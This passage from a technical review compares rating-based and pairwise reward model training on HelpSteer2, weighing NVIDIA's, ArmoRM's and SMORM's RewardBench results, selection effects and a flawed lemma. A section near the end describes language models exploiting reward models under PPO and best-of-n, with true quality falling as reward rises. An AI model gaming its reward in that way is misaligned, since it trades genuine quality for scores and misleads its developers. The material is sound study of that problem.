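The plain model's deficit of 1.5 points is about twice the standard error, so it is more likely to be real. But the standard error accounts only for the choice of test pairs. A second training run on the same data would also produce a somewhat different model, and Wang and colleagues report only one score per method.

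### Does preference strength explain the near tie?

The margin loss uses the same strength labels as the scaled loss, but it scored the same overall as the plain loss and did worst of all in harder chat. This suggests that using strength is not enough to make pairwise choices as good as ratings. The evidence that it is enough is the scaled loss's gain of 1.2 points over the plain loss. That gain is about one and a half standard errors, and the scaled loss was the best of the three losses the team tried.

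NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the successor dataset, nevertheless used the scaled loss for its conventional reward models and cited the earlier result as the reason. It did not train regression models alongside them, so it offers no new comparison.

The first half of the claim, that format matters little, has better support, but partly because the two kinds of label rarely conflict in this dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared them on 6,667 of HelpSteer2's training pairs. The preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 pairs, an equal rating in 1,052, and the lower rating in only 121, or 2%. A regression model and a Bradley-Terry model that both learned their labels perfectly would therefore agree on nearly every pair in which the ratings differ.

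The base model may also have made the format less important. Wang and colleagues list a RewardBench score of 84.0% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no reward-model training and simply answered which response was better. The model already had much of the knowledge that a reward model needs, and either kind of label could bring it out. NVIDIA's older regression model, built from Llama-3-70B with HelpSteer2's five attributes, scored 88.8%. Moving to the newer base model raised that to 92.4%, a gain twelve times the difference between the two formats.

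### What the experiment did not match

The prompts and responses came from the same dataset, but the two methods didn't learn from equal amounts of it:

| | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 20,300 rated responses | 6,766 pairs, or 13,532 responses |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Responses processed in total | about 40,600 | about 13,500 |
| Computing time, in hours on a machine with eight GPUs | 24 | 8 |

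The regression models processed three times as many responses as the Bradley-Terry models and used three times as much computing time. The Bradley-Terry training data lacked a third of the responses because NVIDIA had removed pairs with no clear winner. The regression data still included the ratings of those responses.

Ratings make use of annotators' work on evenly matched responses. That is a real advantage for a developer deciding which labels to buy, but a confounding factor for a researcher asking which loss trains a better model from the same information. The rating models' second pass over the data is easier to defend. Wang and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one pass, so each method got roughly the amount of training that suited it.

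A more serious problem is that the team used RewardBench scores to choose which models to report. For every method it tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the network's weights. It saved copies of the network during training, kept the last one and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. Each figure in the first table may therefore be the best of twelve. If twelve equally good copies differed only by independent errors of half a point, the best would look about 0.8 points better than it was. Copies from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. It affects both methods, but not necessarily equally.

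To combine the five-attribute model's outputs into one score, the team tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, about four million combinations, and picked the best on RewardBench. Even with this advantage, the model scored 0.6 points below the helpfulness-only model, which needs no weights. Predicting five attributes at once may have reduced accuracy, but the difference is again too small to tell.

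After publishing their results, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of HelpSteer2's prompts share seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. Often the shared words were only a stock opening, such as a request to act as a novelist. When the researchers removed these prompts and retrained their best model, its score fell by 0.4 points. Since both methods used the same prompts, the overlap doesn't obviously favor either one.

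### Forty smaller base models

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Researchers at the University of Southern California trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters twice each, once on HelpSteer2's five ratings and once on its preferences. For the preferences, they used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't account for how strong each preference was.

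The team tried ten learning rates for each method and each base model. It picked the final pairwise models by their accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation pairs, not on RewardBench, and used the same pairs to choose the weights for the five attributes. This avoids the main selection problem of the NVIDIA experiment. The amounts of data were still unequal, because the rating models made two passes through all the ratings while the pairwise models made one pass through the filtered pairs.

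Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 base models. Averaging the published scores gives 75.6% for regression and 62.6% for Bradley-Terry, a gap of about 13 points. Here are some of the results:

| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 78.9 | 54.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.3 | 60.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
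| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 2.8 |
| Falcon3-1B | 53.9 | 54.8 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |

Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. But the 37 wins out of 40 aren't independent, because all the models learned from the same data with the same two training procedures. A weakness in one procedure would affect many of the comparisons.

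Phi-3-small is the only base model above two billion parameters for which Bradley-Terry beat regression, and the reason seems to be that its regression model did badly in reasoning. It scored 57.0% there, while the regression model built on the smaller Phi-3-mini scored 83.6%. Regression was still ahead for Phi-3-small in both chat categories.

### Does the gap close as models get stronger?

According to the study, the gap arises because regression depends less on the quality of the base model. The study describes the gap as much smaller for stronger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggests that this could explain the near tie at 70 billion parameters.

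Its own results don't support this. The gap for Gemma-2-9B is 15.8 points, which is above the average for all 40 models. Sorting the models into the three size groups that the study uses elsewhere gives these averages:

| Parameters | Base models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
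| 6 billion and over | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

The gap is smallest among the smallest models. Six base models have a gap of less than three points in either direction. All of them except Phi-3-small have fewer than three billion parameters and score below 65% with both methods. Neither method produced a good reward model from these five, so there was little room for a difference.

Size is only a rough measure of strength, but ranking the models by their scores would be misleading. The average gap is 20 points among the five models with the best regression scores and about nine among the five with the best Bradley-Terry scores. Each ranking favors models whose training with that method went well, so the gap looks large at the top of the regression ranking and small at the top of the Bradley-Terry ranking. The study's impression that strong models have smaller gaps may come from looking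 at the top of the Bradley-Terry ranking.

The gap could still close somewhere between 10 and 70 billion parameters, but the only evidence for that comes from a different experiment, which used another team's training procedure.

### Signs that the pairwise training failed

From the smallest group of models to the largest, regression scores improve by 14 points and Bradley-Terry scores by only three. The difference is clearest in the three larger Falcon3 models. As the base model grows from 3 to 7 to 10 billion parameters, the regression score rises from 75.2% to 82.7% to 85.9%, while the Bradley-Terry score falls from 58.8% to 58.1% to 57.7%. A larger model normally makes a better reward model, and it is hard to see why pairwise labels alone would remove that advantage.

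Results in ordinary chat, RewardBench's easiest category for most models, support the same conclusion. The worst of the 40 regression models got 84.6% there, and 37 of the 40 Bradley-Terry models scored lower. The Bradley-Terry version of Falcon3-10B got 53.1%, which is close to guessing. In NVIDIA's experiment, the plain Bradley-Terry model scored 97.5% in this category, slightly more than either regression model. The average gap in the 40-model results is larger in ordinary chat, at about 20 points, than in harder chat, where it is 9 points and the pairwise models average 49%. If pairwise choices simply carried less information than ratings, we would expect the loss to appear first when the two responses are close in quality.

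*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* mentions much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry method, which made good reward models harder to obtain. The paper treats this as a drawback of the method, but the settings used may equally be the cause.

Too little training is another possible cause. At 64 pairs per step, one pass through the preferences takes about 106 steps, while two passes through the ratings, at 64 responses per step, take about 635. NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models needed only about 53 steps, but they started from a much stronger network. A small network may not have learned to turn its hidden states into a useful score in so few steps, and the learning rates in the search, at most 0.000005, keep the change per step small. Nobody has published the longer runs that would test this.

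Other teams got better results from the same preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues compared several losses that all use preference strength, and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 72% and 84% with them, compared with 68.7% here. The best of those scores slightly exceeds the 83.2% that regression reached in the 40-model study. The information about preference strength may account for some of the improvement, but in NVIDIA's experiment it added about one point at most.

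Training choices can change regression results by similar amounts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained regression models on HelpSteer2's ratings as a baseline for a combined method. Two of their base models also appear among the 40:

| Base model | Zhang and colleagues | 40-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.8 | 64.6 |
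| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 66.0 | 77.6 |

The data, the base model and the type of loss are the same, yet the scores differ by 9 and 12 points. Some of this may come from how the teams combined the attributes. The 40-model study searched for the best weights, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken a plain average, which gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. Still, differences in set-up between two teams using the same method changed the scores by nearly as much as the average gap between the two methods.

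The results from the 40 models suggest that, with a fairly standard training procedure and a small base model, regression on HelpSteer2 usually works and plain Bradley-Terry training often doesn't. This is useful to a developer with little time for tuning, but it doesn't show that a well-trained pairwise model would be 13 points worse.

### A more closely matched test from 2026

The evidence so far is also dated. All the base models came out between September 2023 and December 2024, and the comparisons use the original RewardBench, on which the best models already scored above 90% in 2024. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2, but they adopted the pairwise formulation for their own work, so their results don't compare it with regression on matched data. The results on RM-Bench, which tests for subtler errors, don't provide that comparison either. The regression baselines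 that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored about 52% on it, barely above guessing, but the pairwise models in that study learned from other data.

In October 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski published a comparison that avoids several of the earlier problems. It was part of their work on selecting responses across prompts and used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Both methods learned from the same 13,334 responses, in 6,667 pairs. The regression models predicted each response's helpfulness rating, and the Bradley-Terry models used the plain loss.

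The researchers ran 24 tuning trials per method, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and other settings. They judged the trials on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, then trained five final models per method, each with a different random seed. For the smaller base model, they settled on two passes for regression and one for Bradley-Terry, as NVIDIA had. They also used a learning rate for Bradley-Terry that was about five times as high as for regression, and slightly above the highest value tried in the 40-model study.

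The main test used 378 prompts from the first HelpSteer dataset, with four responses each. A reward model got a pair right if it gave the higher score to the response with the higher human rating. The table shows the average over the five runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 68.1% (67.2–69.3) | 69.1% (66.0–70.9) |
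| Bradley-Terry, plain | 66.8% (62.5–71.4) | 63.2% (59.4–65.4) |
| Bradley-Terry, with the rating gap as margin | 66.8% (63.2–71.4) | 65.6% (62.3–69.8) |
| Squared error on win or loss | 62.9% (62.3–63.6) | 61.1% (51.5–66.5) |

With the larger model, regression led plain Bradley-Terry by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 3.3, so the lead could be chance. With the smaller model, it led by 5.9 points, and the worst regression run beat the best Bradley-Terry run. These results are consistent with the idea that a weak base model hurts regression less than it hurts Bradley-Terry, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

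The runs also confirm that pairwise training is less stable. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scores of five regression runs spanned about two points, while those of five Bradley-Terry runs spanned nine. The best Bradley-Terry run scored above all the regression runs, and the worst scored below them all, so an experiment with one run per method could have found either method clearly better.

The models in the last row of the table also used squared error, but on win-or-loss labels, which don't show how good either response was. They did worst at both sizes, so regression's advantage evidently comes from the actual ratings, not from squared error alone.

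However, this test favors regression because it checks the models against ratings. Regression's advantage disappears on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, where annotators' preferences decide the winner. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two main methods got 74.5% and 74.8% of these pairs right, and the models trained on wins and losses, which had done worst on the ratings, got 75.3%. At 0.6 billion, the best settings in the tuning search gave 74.4% for Bradley-Terry and 71.8% for regression. As in the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5's labels, each kind of model tends to score better when tested on the kind of label it was trained on.

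Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how often the larger models disagreed about which of two responses was better. A regression model trained on ratings and a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairwise choices ordered 21% of the HelpSteer pairs differently. Two versions of a model trained with the same method and settings differed on 15% to 19%, so switching methods changed the judgments only a little more than retraining did.

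## What is gained by training on both?

Training NVIDIA's best regression model further on pairwise choices raised its RewardBench score from 93.0% to 93.7%, which could be chance. Work on smaller models reports gains of up to 14 points from combining the two kinds of data, but much of that is due to the poor scores of the models trained on only one kind.

Training on both should bring some gain, because ratings place responses to different prompts on one scale and choices separate responses that have the same rating. Methods that use both differ mainly in which part of the network they train on each type of label.

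### Ratings first, then choices

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, then trained that regression model on the preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss. At the start of the second stage, the model's scores were predicted ratings, mostly between 0 and 4, and they already put most pairs in the right order. A Bradley-Terry model that starts from a chat model lacks this initial ordering, and its loss is high at first. The second stage doesn't constrain the scores to stay between 0 and 4, so the final model is a Bradley-Terry model.

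These are the RewardBench scores with and without the rating stage, in percent:

| Pairwise loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With all three losses, the pairwise model scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when it started from the regression model. The evidence that training on choices improves a rating-trained model is weaker. The regression model scored 93.0% before the second stage. The scaled loss raised that score, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the plain loss lowered it.

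That gain of 0.7 points is close to the standard error of at most about 0.8 points for a difference between two models, and it comes from few test pairs. In harder chat, the two-stage model got about seven more of the 456 pairs right, and in safety it got about two more wrong. As before, the team used RewardBench to choose which saved copy of each model to report. The model it retrained without the prompts that overlap with RewardBench scored 93.3%, only 0.3 points above the original regression model.

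NVIDIA didn't carry the rating stage over to its next dataset. The scaled Bradley-Terry models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* start directly from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### Which labels carried the gain?

If the gain is real, it could come from the annotators' preferences, from the pairwise loss, or simply from more training. Wang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out:

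| Training after the helpfulness ratings | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 93.7% |
| Pairs made from the ratings, scaled loss | 92.9% |
| Preferences, including disputed pairs | 92.7% |
| Preferences, including disputed pairs and outlying votes | 92.3% |

The model in the third row had the same starting point and loss as the best one, but its pairs came from the helpfulness ratings it had already learned. It didn't improve, so neither extra training nor the pairwise loss alone explains the gain, which seems to come from the new judgments.

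However, by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's count, only 1,173 of the 6,667 training pairs (about 18%) have a winner that can't be inferred from the ratings. The remaining pairs add at most a somewhat different measure of how much better one response is than the other.

The result with the plain loss doesn't fit this explanation well. That model learned from the same 1,173 new winners, yet its score fell to 92.7%. Either the new judgments help only when used with the strength labels, or differences of this size are mostly chance.

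The quality of the preferences matters at least as much as having them. The entire gain disappeared when the team put back the disputed pairs, and the score fell further when it also put back the outlying votes.

### Why the reverse order did worse

The team also trained in the opposite order, first on preferences with the scaled loss and then on helpfulness ratings. This model scored 92.2%, compared with 93.0% for the model trained on ratings alone.

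Wang and colleagues blame the range of the scores. Their Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. If a model gives −35 to a response rated 2, the squared error is 1,369, so the rating stage begins with very large corrections that could damage what the network has learned.

The range they cite comes from their final model, which they trained in the normal order and then altered further, so the model in the reverse-order experiment may have had a different range. The explanation would also be easy to test by replacing every score r with (r + 35)/10, which would turn −35 into 0 and 5 into 4 without changing the order of any responses. If the model still did worse, the score range wouldn't be the cause. Another possible cause is that the last training stage has the most influence on a model's final scores, and RewardBench tests choices rather than ratings.

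### Extrapolating the change in weights

NVIDIA raised the score from 93.7% to 94.1% without further training by using ExPO, a method that *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) introduced for chat models. ExPO moves a network's weights a little further in the direction that training moved them, which may improve the network further if that direction was useful.

Let θ₀ be the weights of the regression model and θ₁ the weights after the pairwise stage. The new weights are:

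θ = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀)

A factor of a = 0 gives the regression model and a = 1 gives the two-stage model. NVIDIA used a = 1.52, so if training had changed one weight from 0.20 to 0.30, extrapolation would set it to 0.352.

The justification is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance:

quality at θ ≈ quality at θ₁ + (a − 1) × (slope of quality at θ₁, in the direction θ₁ − θ₀)

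The method therefore helps if quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped. If training had already reached the best point along the line, going further would make the model worse. Even when quality is still rising, the approximation fails if the step is too large, so developers have to search for a good factor.

NVIDIA tried factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, found 1.6 best, and then tried every hundredth from 1.51 to 1.69. Testing these 28 factors produced a gain of 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single model's score. A model with a factor of 1.52 is almost identical to one with 1.53, so the finer search probably picked a factor that happened to get a few more test pairs right. Most of the reported gain came from the reasoning score, which rose from 96.7% to 98.1%, while harder chat stayed the same and ordinary chat fell by half a point.

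### Using choices to weight the ratings

A reward model can also learn different things from the two kinds of data. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings to teach its model, ArmoRM, to recognize separate qualities, and pairwise choices to teach it how much each quality matters for a given prompt. With a fixed weighted sum, factual accuracy would count as much in a limerick as in advice about a medicine dose.

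They started from a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama-3-8B and kept its weights fixed. They then fitted a linear layer to its hidden states, using ratings from eight datasets. The layer had 19 outputs, one for each attribute, including the five HelpSteer attributes, five ratings from GPT-4, and measures of safety and code quality. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes from different datasets separate because different judges had rated them under different guidelines. Most responses had ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes, so the squared error left out the missing ones.

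A small second network, the gating network, then reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two attributes:

| | Correctness | Style | Total for a question about medicine | Total for a limerick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

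For medicine, the weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, and for the limerick they are reversed. The attribute scores are the same in both cases, but a different response wins.

Before applying the weights, the team corrected for length. Most of the 19 outputs were higher for wordier responses, and since the weights can't be negative, no combination of them could undo this. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity v from every output:

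corrected rᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ v

It chose each λᵢ so that the corrected output had no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.6. A long response with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.5 gets a corrected score of 0.50, and a short one with 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.58, so the short response now scores higher. But the correction penalizes useful detail along with padding, so if longer answers in the reference data really were more helpful on average, it removes that advantage too.

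Only the gating network learns from pairwise choices. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an adjustable scale β:

loss = −log σ( β(R_A − R_B) )

R is the weighted total. Since these totals differ by small fractions, the team started β at 100, which turns a 0.01 lead for A into a 73% chance that A is preferred. Scaling by β lets the pairwise choices determine how strongly a difference in totals affects the predicted preference, without stretching the attribute scores.

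In mid-2024, these additions raised the average score on RewardBench's four main categories from 84.7% for the original Bradley-Terry model to 90.8%. The published totals, 83.6% and 89.0%, also count a set of older tests at half weight. The score for harder chat rose from 65.1% to 76.8% and the score for reasoning from 86.4% to 97.3%, while the score for ordinary chat fell by 2.5 points. ArmoRM, which has eight billion parameters, came within about a point of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

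Since the network was frozen, any improvement must come from how ArmoRM uses the hidden states. For any one prompt, its total score is a linear function of the hidden state, as in the original Bradley-Terry model, but the weights of that function change with the prompt. This suggests that the original model's hidden states held information about quality that its single output layer didn't use.

The experiment can't show which addition mattered most, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues report only the complete model. ArmoRM was also trained on far more data than NVIDIA's models. By Zhang and colleagues' count, it used about 585,000 rated examples and a million pairs. Some of the pairs were converted from ratings, so not all added new judgments.

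ArmoRM was also trained on ratings after pairwise choices, the order that failed for NVIDIA. But its new linear layer could match the scale of the ratings immediately, and the frozen network couldn't lose anything it had learned.

### Two outputs on one network

Zhang and colleagues trained on both kinds of data at the same time. Their model, SMORM, has one output for pairwise choices and a separate output for every rated attribute, all on top of the same hidden state h. The joint loss is:

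loss = average over pairs of −log σ( w · h(x, A) − w · h(x, B) ) + average over rated responses of ‖V h(x, y) − s‖²

Here w contains the weights of the pairwise output, V contains the weights of the attribute outputs, and s contains a response's ratings. The second term sums the squared errors over all attributes. The ratings don't directly change w, and the choices don't directly change V, but both change the shared network that produces h.

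The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, which makes the method appealing in practice because pairwise choices are plentiful but careful ratings of several attributes are scarce. After training, a developer can use the pairwise output, the plain average of the attribute outputs, or the average of those two scores.

Zhang and colleagues combined 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences, with HelpSteer2's ratings. In a larger setting, they combined 400,000 pairs with UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. These are the RewardBench scores, in percent:

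| Base model and ratings | Pairwise output, trained alone | Pairwise output, joint | Attribute outputs, trained alone | Attribute outputs, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Both outputs improved in every setting, and by much more than NVIDIA's model did. The pairwise output gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points, and the attribute outputs gained between 4.4 and 13.9. With Mistral-7B and HelpSteer2, the attribute outputs' score on RM-Bench also rose from 52.0% to 64.4%.

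However, the joint models were trained on more data than the models they were compared with. In the first row, the joint model was trained on 40,000 pairs and about 20,000 rated responses, while each of the others was trained on only one of these sets. Showing that combining the formats helps would require a pairwise model trained on the same 40,000 pairs plus HelpSteer2's own preferences, so that it also had the added responses, but with pairwise labels.

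The pairwise scores in the "trained alone" column also come from another team's earlier paper, not from new training runs. That paper introduced GRM, a reward model that is still trained to generate text while it learns to score. SMORM outscores the best version of GRM, a stronger baseline than the plain pairwise model, by 0.3 to 1.5 points across the four settings.

### How much of the gain comes from weak baselines?

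The regression models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, which outscored Zhang and colleagues' with the same base models and ratings, also did about as well as the joint models or better:

| Base model | Ratings alone, Zhang and colleagues | Joint training, Zhang and colleagues | Ratings alone, 40-model study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
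| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 56.8 | 77.7 |

The gain from joint training shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.8 for Gemma and from 13.9 to 2.3 for Mistral when the joint models are compared with the stronger regression models. The comparison is rough because the two teams weighted the attributes differently, and a joint model with better attribute weights might have shown a larger gain.

The Llama result is the most troubling. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs from HelpSteer2's ratings, so the joint model had no extra judgments. It still gained 5.5 points, which they present as a sign of how easily joint training improves attribute scores. But the model trained on ratings alone was barely better than guessing, and even the joint model scored 21 points below the result from the same ratings in the 40-model study. Adding the pairwise loss may have partly repaired a training run that had gone wrong. NVIDIA's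 much stronger regression model gained nothing from pairs made the same way.

Weighting made a large difference in another experiment, where Zhang and colleagues added a gating network like ArmoRM's to their Mistral model and used the same data. The score rose from 79.9% to 89.0%. They don't report a gated model trained on ratings alone, so it is unclear how much joint training contributed to the 89.0%.

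That model is also the basis for their claim that a 7-billion-parameter model can outperform one with 70 billion. The larger model, NVIDIA's regression model built from Llama-3-70B, scored 88.8%, which is 0.2 points lower. NVIDIA's later regression models of the same size scored above 92%.

The table with this comparison also contains an error. It gives Nemotron-4-340B-Reward an average of 93.7%, but NVIDIA lists an overall score of 92.0%. The row has shifted by one column, so the overall score appears under ordinary chat and the reasoning score appears as the average. The error overstates a competing model's average, so it doesn't favor SMORM.

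### What the theory does and doesn't prove

Zhang and colleagues offer three mathematical results in support of joint training. The first is a lemma that uses errors in scores to bound the error in a predicted choice. Let e_A and e_B be the predicted scores of responses A and B minus their true scores. The predicted gap between the responses is then wrong by e_A − e_B. The slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so the predicted chance of preferring A is wrong by at most ¼ |e_A − e_B|.

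The lemma then puts a limit on the average of this quantity:

average error in the predicted chance ≤ ¼ √(2M)

M is the mean squared error of the scores. This step needs an assumption that the lemma leaves out. If both responses have the same mean squared error, then:

average of (e_A − e_B)² = 2M − 2 × average of (e_A e_B)

The limit follows if the last average is zero or positive, as it is for unrelated errors that average zero. The limit can fail if one response's score tends to be too high when the other's is too low. Suppose two responses both have a true score of 2 and the model gives them 2.5 and 1.5. M is 0.25, so the lemma limits the error to 0.18. But the model predicts a 73% chance of preferring the first response when the true chance is 50%, an error of 0.23.

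A corrected limit of ½ √M holds for errors of any kind, and in this example it is 0.25. So Zhang and colleagues are right that a model with accurate scores will also predict choices well, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor of about 1.4.

The reverse is not true, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. A model that adds 10 to every true score predicts choices perfectly, but its mean squared error is 100. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect pairwise training to make predicted ratings more accurate. The RewardBench and RM-Bench results can't show whether it does, because they depend only on the order of scores.

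The second result, a theorem, says that a high pairwise score guarantees a certain average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × pairwise score − ε

Both c and ε are constants. The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, for which the proof gives a formula but no value. If c were 0.5 and ε were 2, pairwise scores of 4 and 2 would guarantee attribute averages of at least 0 and −1, which any response would meet on a scale that starts at 0. Even when one response has a higher guaranteed minimum than another, its actual average can be lower.

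The third result comes closest to explaining why joint training should help. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. For a single parameter, the variance of the best estimate is roughly:

variance = 1 / (information from ratings + information from choices)

If ratings supply 100 units of information and choices supply 50, adding the choices lowers the estimate's variance from 0.010 to 0.0067. Information can't be negative, so adding a second kind of label never makes the estimate less precise.

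This argument assumes that one setting of the shared network is best for both tasks, and that training finds it. When annotators reward different things in the two datasets, training on the choices can move the network away from the best setting for predicting ratings. More data then makes the estimate more precise but moves it towards the wrong value.

Training on both can make one of the outputs slightly worse, as Zhang and colleagues found when they multiplied the rating part of the loss by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. At 10, the pairwise output did marginally worse than a pairwise model trained alone, and at 0.01 the attribute outputs did slightly worse than a regression model trained alone. At 0.1 and 1, both outputs improved, so the multiplier doesn't need to be set precisely.

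### Does the true score keep rising?

The better reason for joint training may be that it makes the reward model's scores harder to exploit. A language model can learn to write long, formulaic answers that a pairwise reward model happens to score highly. If the reward model is also trained to predict correctness, coherence and verbosity, its hidden states have to distinguish these qualities, and its pairwise output may then rely less on length or style.

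Zhang and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B as the language model. In place of human judges, they used a separate seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and treated its scores as the true scores. They then optimized the language model's answers against each reward model under test and checked whether the true score rose along with the reward.

They did this both with best-of-n, raising n from 1 to 405, and by training the language model itself with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They set β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, to zero, which makes the test harsher than normal training.

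When the reward models were trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, the plain pairwise model showed clear signs of being exploited. During PPO, the true score rose slowly and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a reward model built from Gemma-2B, the true score also fell as n increased. GRM did better at first, but the true score still declined later in PPO. With SMORM, the true score kept rising in all of these tests.

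The researchers then trained the reward models on pairs from a different source. Among those built from Gemma-2B, GRM's true score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n, and SMORM again did best. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for choices and one for ratings, worked less well. In best-of-n, this combination did worse than the pairwise model alone because the rating model was weak. When the reward models were built from the stronger Mistral-7B, none was clearly exploited, though SMORM still reached higher true scores than GRM.

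SMORM's pairwise output did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs. The ratings therefore seem to help by shaping the shared network during training, and a developer may not need the attribute scores afterwards.

GPT-4o also compared the PPO-trained language models' answers to 500 prompts. The model trained with SMORM won 75.7% of comparisons against the one trained with the plain pairwise reward model and lost 23.8%. Against the one trained with GRM, it won 69.5% and lost 30.1%. GPT-4o's instructions listed depth and level of detail among the criteria, so longer answers could account for some of these wins.

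These tests are better evidence for joint training than the RewardBench gains, because exploitation is the most important problem to avoid in a reward model. But the joint model was again trained on HelpSteer2's responses, which the pairwise models didn't have, and more varied data in any format could make a reward model harder to exploit.

### Combinations from 2026

More recent work also combines the formats, often outside text. *Think Before You Score* (2026) presents a reward model for generated images that scores each one separately but also learns from pairwise preferences. Separate scoring reduces computation, since scoring 16 outputs takes 16 passes while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Models that compare two outputs directly also often changed their choice when the order changed, especially the smaller models.

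*FairJudge* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that writes out its judgments. When the model compares two responses, it receives a reward of 2 if its choice agrees with their reference scores and 0 otherwise. When it scores a single response, the reward shrinks as its score moves away from the reference. The pairwise task adds no new judgments, since its correct answers come from the reference scores.

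Such converted pairs can be useful, although NVIDIA's experiment suggests otherwise. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes studies in which training on pairs made from numerical labels worked better than predicting the numbers. It improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning in one study and the ordering of speech recordings by quality in another. A pairwise loss ignores differences between prompts, so training can focus on ordering the responses to each one. NVIDIA had already trained its model on the same ratings before using the converted pairs, which left less to gain.

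*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) goes further than SMORM by training the same scores on both kinds of label. Its reward model for music gives one score for musical quality and another for how well a piece fits the request. It first learns from pairs with machine-generated labels, then from 6,647 human-labelled examples. Some of these examples are pairs, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the others are single pieces rated from 1 to 5, trained with regression.

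Sharing a score in this way lets ratings set the offset for each prompt, which choices leave undetermined. In SMORM, ratings can't do this directly because the pairwise output is separate. But the two losses may favor different gaps between scores. If people rate two pieces 4 and 3, and 95% prefer the first, the regression loss favors a gap of 1 and the Bradley-Terry loss favors a gap of 2.9. An adjustable scale like ArmoRM's β can reconcile the losses for this pair, but the same scale won't work for another pair with the same ratings on which listeners split evenly.

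## How well do the scores match human judgments?

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still give them scores that are too high or too low. A model is calibrated if its numbers match human judgments on average, and researchers use the term for two properties. Scores are calibrated if responses that the model scores 3 have an average human rating of 3, and likewise for every other score. Pairwise probabilities are calibrated if people prefer response A in 70% of the cases where the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, and likewise for other probabilities.

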